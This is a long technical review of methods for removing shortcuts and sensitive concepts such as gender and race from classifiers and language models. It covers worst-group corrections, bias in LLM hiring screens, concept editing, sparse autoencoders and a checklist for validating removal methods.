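Four of the five methods need concept labels, which few real datasets have. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels inferred by spectral relevance analysis. This technique computes a heat map for each image, showing which parts influenced the prediction, then clusters similar heat maps. Ideally, one cluster contains the images that the network classified using the shortcut and another contains the rest.

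Labelling groups by clustering worked almost perfectly on Squares. On CelebA Smiling, it assigned 30 images to a minority group that really had ten members, and only six of them belonged there. For four of the nine datasets, including both versions of CelebA Blond, the labels were too poor to use at all. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so a person with some idea of what to look for had to draw most of the clusters by hand.

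On the remaining five datasets, DFR's average gain over no correction fell from 5.9 points with true labels to 2.0 with inferred labels. Group DRO's gain fell less, from 7.3 to 6.5. RR-ClArC lost more than ten points on two datasets but gained seven on Squares, where the inferred labels nearly matched the true ones.

These erratic results probably come from tuning. With two validation images in a minority group, measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a search through many settings will find some that get both images right by luck. Methods with few settings to tune, such as Group DRO, were less affected.

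### Choosing the wrong groups

Developers who notice that a model does worse for women, for example, often rebalance the data by sex. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail, even when the labels are accurate, if they describe the wrong concept.

The study began with a real case in which a chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the data by sex had not helped. The model was using chest drains and monitoring wires as signs of disease, and these appeared in different proportions among men and women. To study the problem, the researchers built four datasets with the same structure. In their X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was a pacemaker. The shortcut held for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other, so a model that relied on it would be less accurate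 for the second group on the biased data.

Balancing by sex doesn't weaken the shortcut, because each sex already makes up half of the data. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis removes the overall correlation. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test data for the two groups with the visible gap, such as men and women. The results are averaged over the four datasets and over Group DRO and resampling.

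| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy in the worse group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Attribute with the visible gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Shortcut and task label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Alloula and colleagues tested four methods and found that grouping data by the attribute with the visible gap worked no better than grouping it at random. Across the four methods, using that attribute hurt performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The best way to narrow a gap between men and women may therefore be to balance an attribute other than sex.

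Using all three attributes worked best because balancing by shortcut and label alone removes the correlation only on average. In the reweighted data, the pacemaker still agrees with the diagnosis for 73% of one sex but only 36% of the other, where the correlation is reversed. Splitting the groups by sex as well removes both correlations. Splitting them at random did little harm, so developers who are unsure which attribute matters lose little by using finer groups, as long as the groups are also split by the shortcut.

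JTT uses no group labels in training, but its results still depended on which groups Alloula and colleagues used to select the final model.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Many datasets contain more than one shortcut. UrbanCars, a dataset of car photographs, has two, the scene behind the car and an object beside it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues used it to show that mitigating one shortcut can amplify another. If developers balance the data by background alone, the object still predicts the label, so a network that had mostly relied on the background may learn to rely on the object instead.

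Balancing the data for two shortcuts requires someone to know about both, and the smallest groups soon become tiny as shortcuts are added. If two independent shortcuts each hold for 95% of images, both fail in only one image in 400. With a third independent shortcut of the same strength, all three fail in only one in 8,000.

Unknown shortcuts are common enough to turn up by accident. When Delzer and Bender looked for gender in CelebA Blond, their clusters often grouped images by background colour. In Camelyon17, they found a black bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue.

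The usual corrections help on UrbanCars but leave a lot of room for improvement. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report a worst-group accuracy of 47.7% with standard training, 65.0% with JTT, 66.2% with DFR and 68.9% with Group DRO. An ensemble of last layers, which Li and colleagues designed for multiple shortcuts, reached 72.1%. On Waterbirds, which has one shortcut, JTT, DFR and Group DRO all reached at least 88%.

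### When the target is a number

Group methods require data that is divided into groups. If a model predicts a number, such as someone's age, instead of a category, developers have to divide the range into intervals, and many combinations of interval and concept value will have few or no training examples.

In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on four such tasks. The table shows average error, so lower is better. Inverse-frequency weighting weights examples in proportion to their rarity.

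| Prediction | Concept | Standard training | Inverse-frequency weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a face, in years | Race | 7.39 | 8.42 | 7.43 |
| Temperature from a photograph of the sky | Camera | 3.68 | 4.25 | 3.62 |
| Poverty index from a satellite image | Country | 0.504 | 0.522 | 0.492 |
| Running time of a program, in milliseconds | Programming language | 268.7 | 253.7 | – |

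Inverse-frequency weighting raised the error on three tasks and lowered it on one. On the poverty task, it reduced the error for combinations with fewer than 20 training images from 0.494 to 0.464, but nearly doubled it for those with more than 100, from 0.256 to 0.485. It could not directly help combinations with no training images, since there was nothing to reweight.

Across all of Xu and colleagues' measures, Group DRO had an average rank of 5.68, slightly better than standard training at 6.41. A form of adversarial training came last at 9.69. They did modestly better with weights that pool information from neighbouring target values and similar concept values. Their best result for age was an error of 7.22 years.

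### When the labels are wrong

Methods that favour rare or difficult examples also favour mislabelled ones. Suppose the suitability label is wrong for 5% of the applicants in each group. The women labelled as suited then include 95 who are suited and 20 who are not. Wrong labels therefore make up 17% of this minority group, compared with about 1% of the men labelled as suited. Giving the groups equal total weight raises the weighted share of wrong labels in the training data from 5% to about 9%.

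JTT is more vulnerable to wrong labels, because it can't distinguish a mislabeled example from a correctly labeled one that the first classifier gets wrong. If the first classifier ignores the wrong labels and otherwise behaves as before, its list of errors will contain 158 applicants, 44 of whom (28%) have wrong labels. JTT then gives those wrong labels extra weight when training the second classifier.

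Errors in the concept labels seem to matter less. Alloula and colleagues corrupted the group labels used by Group DRO and resampling, but not the task labels. Performance declined once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong. Even with half of them wrong, accuracy in the worse group was 74.1%, compared with 70.5% from standard training.

### How much of the shortcut remains?

A corrected classifier can get most minority examples right and still respond to the shortcut. DFR seems especially prone to this because it doesn't change the encoder. Its correction is also confined to the last layer, where further training on biased data could undo it.

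Wang and Lu measured a cue's remaining influence by comparing each image with an edited version in which the cue, such as the background, had been removed or replaced. Their residual score is 0 if the corrected classifier's prediction matches the prediction without the cue. Higher scores mean more of the cue's influence remains.

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: residual | UrbanCars: worst group | UrbanCars: residual |
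|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| JTT | 88.2% | 0.68 | 65.0% | 0.74 |
| DFR | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |

On Waterbirds, all three corrections raised worst-group accuracy by at least 12 points but reduced the residual influence by less than a third. DFR, which refits only the last layer, left slightly less influence than the two methods that train the whole network, so the problem is not limited to last-layer refitting.

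Wang and Lu tested where in the network the cue's influence becomes fixed. They ran the original and edited images through the same classifier and, one layer at a time, replaced the original image's values at the cue's location with those from the edited image. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the information had spread to other parts of the representation. They call this "evidence lock-in", and it occurred in 86% to 93% of the image pairs, typically about 60% of the way through the network.

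After lock-in, correcting the representation at the cue's original location is too late because the information has already spread. A last layer could in principle still learn to ignore that information wherever it has spread, so lock-in alone does not mean that DFR must fail. Wang and Lu's method, which reconstructs the cue's part of the representation before lock-in, lowered the residual to 0.14 on Waterbirds and 0.17 on UrbanCars, and raised worst-group accuracy to 93.8% and 77.3%, respectively. But it needs a mask showing where the cue is in each image, and edited pairs for training, so it suits a background or an object better than gender in a biography.

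### Confidence in the worst group

Some systems express uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels instead of one. Developers choose a threshold on held-out data so that the set contains the right label for, say, 90% of examples. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) found that the rate can fall far below this target for a minority group. In one test on Waterbirds, a standard classifier's sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land.

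The failure barely shows in the overall figure because the group made up only 2.5% of the images used to set the threshold. Missing the target by 39 points in that group lowers the overall figure by about one point.

Setting a separate threshold for each group raised worst-group coverage from 51% to 85% without any retraining. DFR with one shared threshold also reached 85% in this test. Across eight combinations of dataset and encoder, however, the training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones.

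Training still affected how useful the sets were, since with two possible labels, a set that contains both is always right but uninformative. Under separate thresholds, the best corrected classifier gave the worst group smaller sets than standard training did in five of the six settings where Octadion and colleagues could compare them. Separate thresholds also require the concept value, or a good guess at it, for every new example. That value may be easy to obtain when the concept is a background, but using gender brings back the legal difficulty of treating applicants differently according to a protected trait.

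## Do the same problems arise in large language models?

A large language model can screen job applicants without anyone training it as a classifier. The employer writes a prompt with the job description, the résumé and a question, such as whether to interview the candidate. The model's "Yes" or "No" is used as the label. Nobody refits the last layer, so refitting cannot bring a bias back, but the later layers also cannot adapt to an edited representation. The résumé usually has no gender field, so the model infers gender from names, pronouns and other clues.

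When companies train a model on past résumé scores, as some do, the methods from earlier sections apply directly. For example, in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender from such scorers by deleting revealing words or by adversarial training. With a prompted model, the easiest thing to try is telling it not to discriminate.

### When instructions stop working

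In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such instructions on 111 real résumés from information technology. They changed only the name and pronouns, so that each résumé seemed to come from a Black or a White candidate, or from a woman or a man. They measured bias as the difference between groups in how often the model recommended an interview. A perfect screener would have no gap, because the qualifications are identical. If the model picked 60 of the 111 résumés under Black names and 50 under White names, the bias would be 9 percentage points.

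They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and Gemma-3 in two sizes). Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of principles. The main results are averages across these four instructions.

The instructions seemed to work with a simple prompt, as the open models' racial gaps were below 2 points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and the commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The racial gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

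Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet judged one military IT career "interview-worthy" under a Black woman's name and rejected it under a White man's, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

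It is still unclear why the company details had this effect. Karvonen and Marks suspected the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but deleting it left gaps of similar size. They did show that an instruction can work in one prompt and fail in another that differs only in details an employer would naturally include. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar failure with Japanese résumés, where five models favoured women even when told to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

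Removing names did not solve the problem either. When Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college alumni group, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' representations, using a method called affine concept editing:

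1. Run the model on short invented scenarios that signal a person's race or gender, and average the representations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scale the whole to length 1. This gives a direction u for race and another for gender.
3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
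4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace every representation v with v − (u · v − b)u, for both race and gender, at every layer and every position in the text.

Suppose men average 5 along the gender direction and women average 3. The edit for gender sets everyone to 4, while ordinary projection would set everyone to 0, far from the values the later layers normally receive. Setting the values along the directions to zero worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 in early trials but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

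The edit does not guarantee linear guardedness. Dividing by the standard deviations in step 2 usually makes u point in a different direction from the difference between the group averages, so part of that difference remains and a linear probe could still detect it. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not to erase every trace of them.

By that standard the edit worked, bringing bias below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The tests included résumés in which only a college affiliation suggested race, although the directions came from other clues in an unrelated set of texts. They also included a prompt that combined details from General Motors with a demand to be selective.

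The table shows the loss in general ability, measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. It also shows how often each model recommended an interview when the prompt included company details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviews before | Interviews after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
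| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this correction cannot explain all of them. Closing a 12-point gap, the largest they report in their main results, by raising the lower group's rate adds only 6 points to the overall rate. Closing two such gaps, one for race and one for gender, would add 12. The smaller Gemma-3 model's rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit seems to have made it more likely to accept candidates in general. With simple prompts, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

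### Why the edit did so little damage

These results suggest that removing a concept from a representation does not always ruin the main task. The damage that Kumar and colleagues found came from probes trained on data in which concept and task were correlated. The invented scenarios here present the same situation for people of different races and genders. Qualifications should therefore be about the same in each group, and the difference between the group averages should contain little information about qualifications. This resembles the case of κ = 0.5, in which INLP did little harm.

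The edit also removes only one direction per trait at each layer, while INLP may remove hundreds. It removes no more than that, even if a probe can still detect the trait. A developer who kept removing directions until every probe failed would probably encounter the problems with complete erasure described earlier.

Nobody had labelled which of the 111 candidates deserved an interview, so the study cannot show whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates. MMLU is a poor substitute for such labels, since a model could keep its general knowledge and still become worse at judging résumés. The bias measure is also a net figure, so the gap would be zero if the name changed the decision in favour of Black candidates on ten résumés and in favour of White candidates on ten others.

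The tests covered one field of work, two races and two genders, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. They did not cover age, disability, pregnancy or other ethnic groups. An employer needs access to a model's internal representations to make the edit, which rules out commercial models available only through an interface.

### Which groups do the models favour?

The direction of bias has changed as models have developed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 paired job postings each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. An OpenAI model from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.6 points, and OpenAI's 2026 model had no detectable racial gap. The models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gender gap. An edit that pushed decisions a fixed distance towards one group could therefore correct one model and bias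 another. Setting everyone to the midpoint avoids this risk.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) traced much of the present pattern to alignment training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and human norms. They gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's qualifications and demographic traits explicitly. They then compared the results with past experiments in which researchers sent applications to human employers.

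| Comparison | Human employers | Models after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | 4% more often | 13% more often |
| Black relative to White candidates | 32% less often | 9% more often |
| Disabled relative to non-disabled candidates | 41% less often | 6% less often |

They could also compare ten models before and after alignment. Alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large.

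These multiples are less alarming than they sound, because the original effects were small and alignment made the models respond more strongly to everything. The weights on qualifications grew to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their former size. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by roughly 10% to 50%, while the penalty for disability shrank but did not disappear. An edit along race and gender directions is not designed to remove the disability penalty.

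The wording of a job posting can also matter. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidates differed only in stated race or gender. In the race comparisons, each job had one posting with inclusive wording and another with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be code for excluding people.

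| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Under the exclusionary wording, every non-White group still scored at least as high as White candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this wording as penalising non-White candidates because their scores fell the most, but the drop mostly removed a large advantage that the inclusive wording had created.

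The pattern for gender was similar. Women scored 0.13 points lower than men for postings with words such as *competitive* (6.72 versus 6.85) and 0.42 points higher for postings with words such as *supportive* (7.53 versus 7.11). An audit that used only one style of posting could miss most of the bias or get its direction wrong.

### Different representations, similar decisions

A model can represent groups differently and still treat them alike, as earlier comparisons of bias scores with decisions suggested. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B. They computed a direction for expertise by averaging the representations of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic".

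Changing only a person's stated race, gender or income moved the representation along this direction, but not always as stereotypes would predict. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, gave high expertise scores to people described as low-income, Hispanic or Black. When the models screened 111 IT résumés, expertise scores again differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

Fuentes and Mueller pushed the representations along the direction to check whether it could affect decisions. In Gemma-2-2B, pushing towards expertise raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing away lowered it to 24.8%. In Llama-3-8B, pushing away lowered the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. However, a deliberate push can be much larger than the natural differences between groups. Llama-3-8B also often gave higher expertise scores to candidates it rejected, so its ordinary decisions must depend largely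 on something else.

The differences could still matter if a new prompt made the model rely on them. Karvonen and Marks' results make this plausible, since the models they tested treated groups alike until the prompt mentioned a real company. They also looked inside the models for early signs of this bias. Race and gender features under simple prompts appeared to be linked to bias under realistic ones, but there were too few models to draw a firm conclusion.

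### Does editing work elsewhere?

Studies of similar edits on other tasks have had mixed results. In earlier work cited by Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan removed race information from two small models. Bias fell by about half, but the edit generalized poorly to prompts with a different template.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) further supports the idea that an edit can carry over to another task. Directions learned on one task reduced racial bias on another in most settings. The results depended on how the researchers made the pairs of examples that differed in race. With pairs made by simply flipping race, the measured effect of race fell by 0.089 to 0.154, but accuracy dropped the most. With pairs rewritten by a language model, the effect fell by 0.018 to 0.088, with little or no loss of accuracy.

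*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that made recommendations to users whose prompts hinted at their race or gender. Editing the models reduced the influence of these hints by up to 9.2 times as much as instructing them to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased that influence. But the edits in this comparison were five times as strong as needed to delete the direction representing race or gender. At that strength, a value of 1 along the direction becomes −4, so the edit reverses the signal instead of removing it. In Mistral, removing the gender direction greatly reduced gender-related recommendations but left race-related ones almost unchanged.

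The clearest failure comes from *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), which also studied recommendations and found that no single method reduced bias in both the models' representations and their output. In some cases, editing improved the representations but made the recommendations more biased. When the representations had little measured bias to begin with, editing still made the recommendations worse, while a better prompt helped slightly. The reverse happened in hiring, so a developer cannot assume that editing will work better than prompting on a new task.

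### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder offers a different way to find what to remove. It is a network that rewrites a representation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the representation from them. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. A person could then read descriptions of the features a classifier uses, switch off the one for gender and keep those for profession. Because a person would choose which features to remove, the concept could be separated from the task even if the two were perfectly correlated in the training data.

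*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes one for this purpose called spurious correlation removal. It starts with a probe trained on biased data, in which, say, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. It then switches off the features most closely tied to gender and tests the probe on balanced data. The score is

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

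If the biased probe is right 60% of the time, an unbiased one 95%, and the edited one 67%, the score is 0.07/0.35 = 0.2, so the edit recovered a fifth of the lost accuracy.

Real scores are not much better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured a standard autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B at 0.17 with ten features switched off and 0.35 with 500. But he found the test unreliable. On artificial data with known features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more features switched off, better autoencoders tended to score worse. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the approach works.

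Tests on actual decisions are more informative. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responded to mentions of Black patients and also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they asked the model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46%.

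The advantage disappeared when the models assessed realistic patient notes. Switching off all the identified race features changed the models' preference between "Yes" and "No" by less than 3% in every task. It slightly reduced racial bias in two of the five tasks, while telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced bias in four and overcorrected in the fifth.

Setting a feature to zero may be too crude a way to remove a concept. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared removing concepts through autoencoder features with removing them through the model's ordinary neurons. The autoencoder did better in 38 of 40 comparisons when they weakened each feature according to how strongly its value indicated the concept, but in only 19 when they set features to zero. They mostly tested topics, emotions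 and parts of speech, so it is unclear whether weakening features would also help with race or gender.

It can also be hard to predict what switching off a feature will do. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), switching off single features sometimes reduced stereotyping and sometimes increased it. For disability, stereotyping increased on average with one set of autoencoders and decreased with another. No feature had a stable effect across social categories such as gender and disability.

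Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but spread among clinical concepts in realistic ones. A developer would then have to decide whether a feature for, say, high blood pressure in pregnancy is medical evidence or a stand-in for race. Switching it off could reduce the bias but also remove information a doctor needs.

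## How should someone test a removal method before relying on it?

Kumar and colleagues recommend two tests for any removal method. One applies the method to a clean classifier and checks that the result still ignores the concept. The other is the spuriousness score. Neither test shows whether a simpler method would do as well or whether the result holds on data from other sources. The table adds six checks and orders them to expose a bad method early.

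| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the aim, the expected shift and the fairness measure | A method built for a different goal | Whether the method works |
| 2. Train two baselines | A complicated method that adds nothing | A shortcut that nobody has labelled |
| 3. Apply the method to a clean classifier | Damage, and new reliance on the concept | A method that does nothing |
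| 4. Compute the spuriousness score | Extra errors in the minority group | The cause of those errors |
| 5. Attack the representation with fresh probes | Information left about the concept | Whether the classifier uses it |
| 6. Change the concept in the input | Use of the concept | Use of proxies that the edit leaves alone |
| 7. Report accuracy and error rates for every group | A gap that closed because one group did worse | Wrong labels, and groups without labels |
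| 8. Repeat at several values of κ and on another source | Success that depends on one dataset | Changes after deployment |

### Before applying the method

For a spurious concept, the aim is accuracy on new data, so the developer should write down how much κ is likely to change. For a sensitive concept, the developer should name one fairness measure, because demographic parity and equal true-positive rates usually conflict. It also helps to set a limit on lost accuracy and to say whether the claim of removal applies to the representation or only to the decisions. These choices should come before the later checks, which produce dozens of numbers, because almost any method will look good on some of them. If the label depends on the concept, as it often does with negation, the developer can stop here.

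The two baselines are a classifier with no removal and one trained on balanced groups. Both should use the same encoder as the new method and get as much tuning. Delzer and Bender note that standard training has sometimes matched or beaten the newest corrections in independent comparisons.

Average accuracy on familiar data is a poor basis for the comparison. In one of Delzer and Bender's tissue datasets, the uncorrected network classified 99% of the validation images correctly. On test images with equal numbers from every group, it classified 55.3% correctly overall and 9.2% in the worst group.

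### Does a clean classifier stay clean?

The third check has four steps:

1. Keep only the training examples with one concept value, such as the men, and balance their task labels.
2. Train a task classifier on them.
3. Fit the removal method on the full data, with the usual correlation, and apply it to this classifier.
4. Compare the classifier's scores and decisions before and after, group by group.

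Balancing in the first step matters because 400 of the 500 men are suited, so a classifier trained on all of them would learn to favour acceptance. Balancing leaves 200 men.

If accuracy falls equally in every group, the method has probably damaged task features. If an accuracy gap opens between applicants who fit the usual gender pattern and those who don't, the classifier has started to use gender, and the developer should reject the method.

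A test that compares only decisions can miss a failure. In the earlier LEACE example, no decision changed, but suited women scored higher than suited men after the removal. An employer who filled 100 places by ranking applicants by score would take all 100 suited women and no men, although suited women and suited men had tied before the removal.

If a method retrains the network, the developer should also continue standard training on the same data and compare the two results, since the new data alone may teach the network the shortcut.

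A method that does nothing would pass the third check, so it is worth also testing the removal method on a deliberately biased classifier, trained on data with κ close to 1, to see whether the classifier's reliance on the concept falls.

### When the clean reference is poor

The classifier from the second step also supplies the reference for the spuriousness score, which compares accuracy on the minority group with a clean classifier's. That reference can be wrong in several ways:

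- The subset may be too small. A classifier trained on 200 men may do worse than a clean classifier could. If the reference drops from 80% to 70%, a classifier that gets 60% of the minority group right scores 0.14 instead of 0.25.
- The groups may look different. A classifier trained only on men may misread women's applications for reasons that have nothing to do with using gender. Training a second reference on women alone gives some warning of this, because the two should roughly agree.
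- The concept labels may be wrong. The concept then still varies within the subset, and the supposedly clean classifier can learn to use it.
- The task may need the concept. A classifier that has never seen negation lacks knowledge that it needs to label sentences with *not* in them.

The score also doesn't show whether minority accuracy is above or below the reference. If the reference is 80%, minority accuracies of 70% and 90% both give 0.125, though 90% suggests that the method has overcorrected. Reporting the minority and reference accuracies alongside the score makes the direction clear.

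Chance also affects the score. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, then with 200 minority applicants and accuracies of 60% and 80%, the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from about 0.15 to 0.35. Since the score cannot be negative, even a perfectly clean classifier would score about 0.04 on average with a sample of this size.

### Probing what is left

The developer should train new probes after removal and test them on examples that were not used to fit the method or train the probes. Ravfogel and colleagues distinguish guardedness in a whole population from guardedness in a finite dataset, and leave open how closely guardedness in the dataset guarantees it in the population.

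A test's result can depend on the kind of probe used. A nearest-neighbour probe reached 57.3% accuracy on the tweets from which the autoencoder had erased race, but a neural network reached only 52.9%. With a base rate of 50.1%, testing with the neural network alone would have revealed less than half of the leak. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* warns that much earlier work relied on a small network with one hidden layer, which can make erasure look better than it is.

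If a method aims to remove only the concept's own features, the developer should compare the probe's accuracy with κ rather than 50%. For the applicants, a result near 80% is inconclusive, as explained earlier, while a clearly higher result means that gender can be predicted better from the representation than from suitability alone. Training and testing the probe on equal numbers from all four groups lowers κ to 0.5, so 50% becomes a sensible reference again, but this leaves only 400 of the 1,000 applicants.

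A method meant to erase a concept completely has to meet a stricter standard. After erasure, probes should predict the concept no more accurately than the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The base rate can be above 50%. In another of the paper's tweet datasets, 63.1% of the tweets have the same race label, so probe accuracies of 62.4% to 64.1% after erasure mean that the probes found almost no information about race.

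An attacker who knows how an edit works may also be able to reverse it. The same paper tested edits that make a language model's representations of toxic prompts resemble those of non-toxic ones. One edit, which matches the averages and covariances of the two groups, cut a fresh probe's accuracy at detecting toxicity from 86.8% to 71.3%. A prompt's topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so the edit seemed to have removed all other information about toxicity. After the researchers reversed the edit mathematically, a probe reached 84.9%. The developer should try this attack on any edit that has an exact inverse, which projections do not.

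For a classifier with more than two classes, training a probe on the predicted labels is also worthwhile, because the labels can reveal a concept that linear probes cannot detect in the representation.

### Changing the input

Editing the input is a more direct way to test whether a classifier uses a concept such as gender. A developer can swap the name, pronouns and gender entry in each application and see whether the score or decision changes. The developer should count changes that favour men separately from changes that favour women, because the two can cancel out in an average.

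This check compares each application with an edited copy of itself, so it needs fewer examples than a comparison of groups. If none of 300 edits changes a decision, the true rate of change is probably below 1%. That figure applies only to the edits made, and proxies left in the application, such as hobbies, could still affect decisions.

Some concepts offer no obvious edit. Nobody can say, for example, how a tweet would read if its author were of another race.

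### How many examples are enough?

Reporting accuracy and error rates for every group shows whether a method narrowed gaps by making some groups worse off, and whether an average hides a group's losses. When Delzer and Bender applied DFR to one of their datasets of blond and non-blond celebrities, accuracy averaged over groups rose from 72.7% to 73.1%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%.

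Differences that small may be due to chance. Suppose a classifier gets 60 out of 100 suited women right. The standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.049

and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many women. An interval of ±3 points takes about 1,000.

If a second classifier gets 70 right out of a different 100 women, its difference from the first could easily be due to chance, because the interval around that difference is ±13 points. Testing both on the same women gives a clearer answer. Suppose the second corrects 14 of the first one's errors and makes 4 new ones. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time.

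Tuning inflates the measured accuracy if the developer reports the same score used to choose the settings. For example, if a developer tries 20 settings that each have a true accuracy of 60%, and tests each on a separate sample of 100, the best will score about 69% on average. The final figure should therefore come from data that was not used to choose the settings.

Both versions of Delzer and Bender's hair-colour task had only two validation images in each minority group. The uncorrected network's worst-group accuracy was 50% in validation for both versions, but 38.2% and 40.6% in testing. With two images, even a score of zero is compatible with a true accuracy as high as 84%.

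### Other correlations and other sources

To learn how a method behaves at another κ, the developer has to refit it on training data with that κ. Probe-based methods in particular do more damage as κ rises. Changing the mix of groups in the test data adds no information to the seventh check, because average accuracy is the average of the group accuracies weighted by group size.

The training sets should be the same size, because otherwise the difference in size could explain the result. The developer could use 400 applicants in each training set. At κ = 0.5, each of the four groups would have 100 applicants. At κ = 0.9, the two larger groups would have 180 each and the two minority groups would have 20 each.

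Testing on data from another source shows whether each group's accuracy holds when the inputs look different. For the applicants, this might mean data from another office or another year. This test is important because, in the medical studies described earlier, a correction that narrowed a gap in one hospital unit widened it in another.

### What the labels record

Most of these checks need concept labels, and random errors in those labels can make a biased classifier look fairer. The original classifier accepts 95% of the 400 suited men and 60% of the 100 suited women, a gap of 35 points. If 10% of the gender labels in each group are wrong, the suited applicants labelled as women are 90 women and 40 men, and the classifier accepts 71% of them. It accepts 94% of those labelled as men, so the measured gap shrinks to 23 points even though the classifier's decisions are the same.

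Some labels record a different concept from the one they name. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* acknowledges that the race labels in the tweet datasets are proxies based on dialect. The labels separate African-American English from Standard American English, so a Black author who writes in the standard dialect gets the same label as most White authors. If a probe fails after erasure, dialect has become hard to detect, but the classifier could still treat Black authors differently because of their names or the places they mention.

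The labels in Bias in Bios allow only two genders, and Kumar and colleagues define the spuriousness score and κ only for concepts with two values. When a concept has more values, a developer can still report accuracy for every group, but a sample of 1,000 applicants may include only a few non-binary people. Even if a classifier makes five correct decisions out of five, its true accuracy for that group could be 48%.

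Guessing the labels by clustering often fails. Asking applicants is usually better, though some will decline to answer, and they may differ from those who answer.

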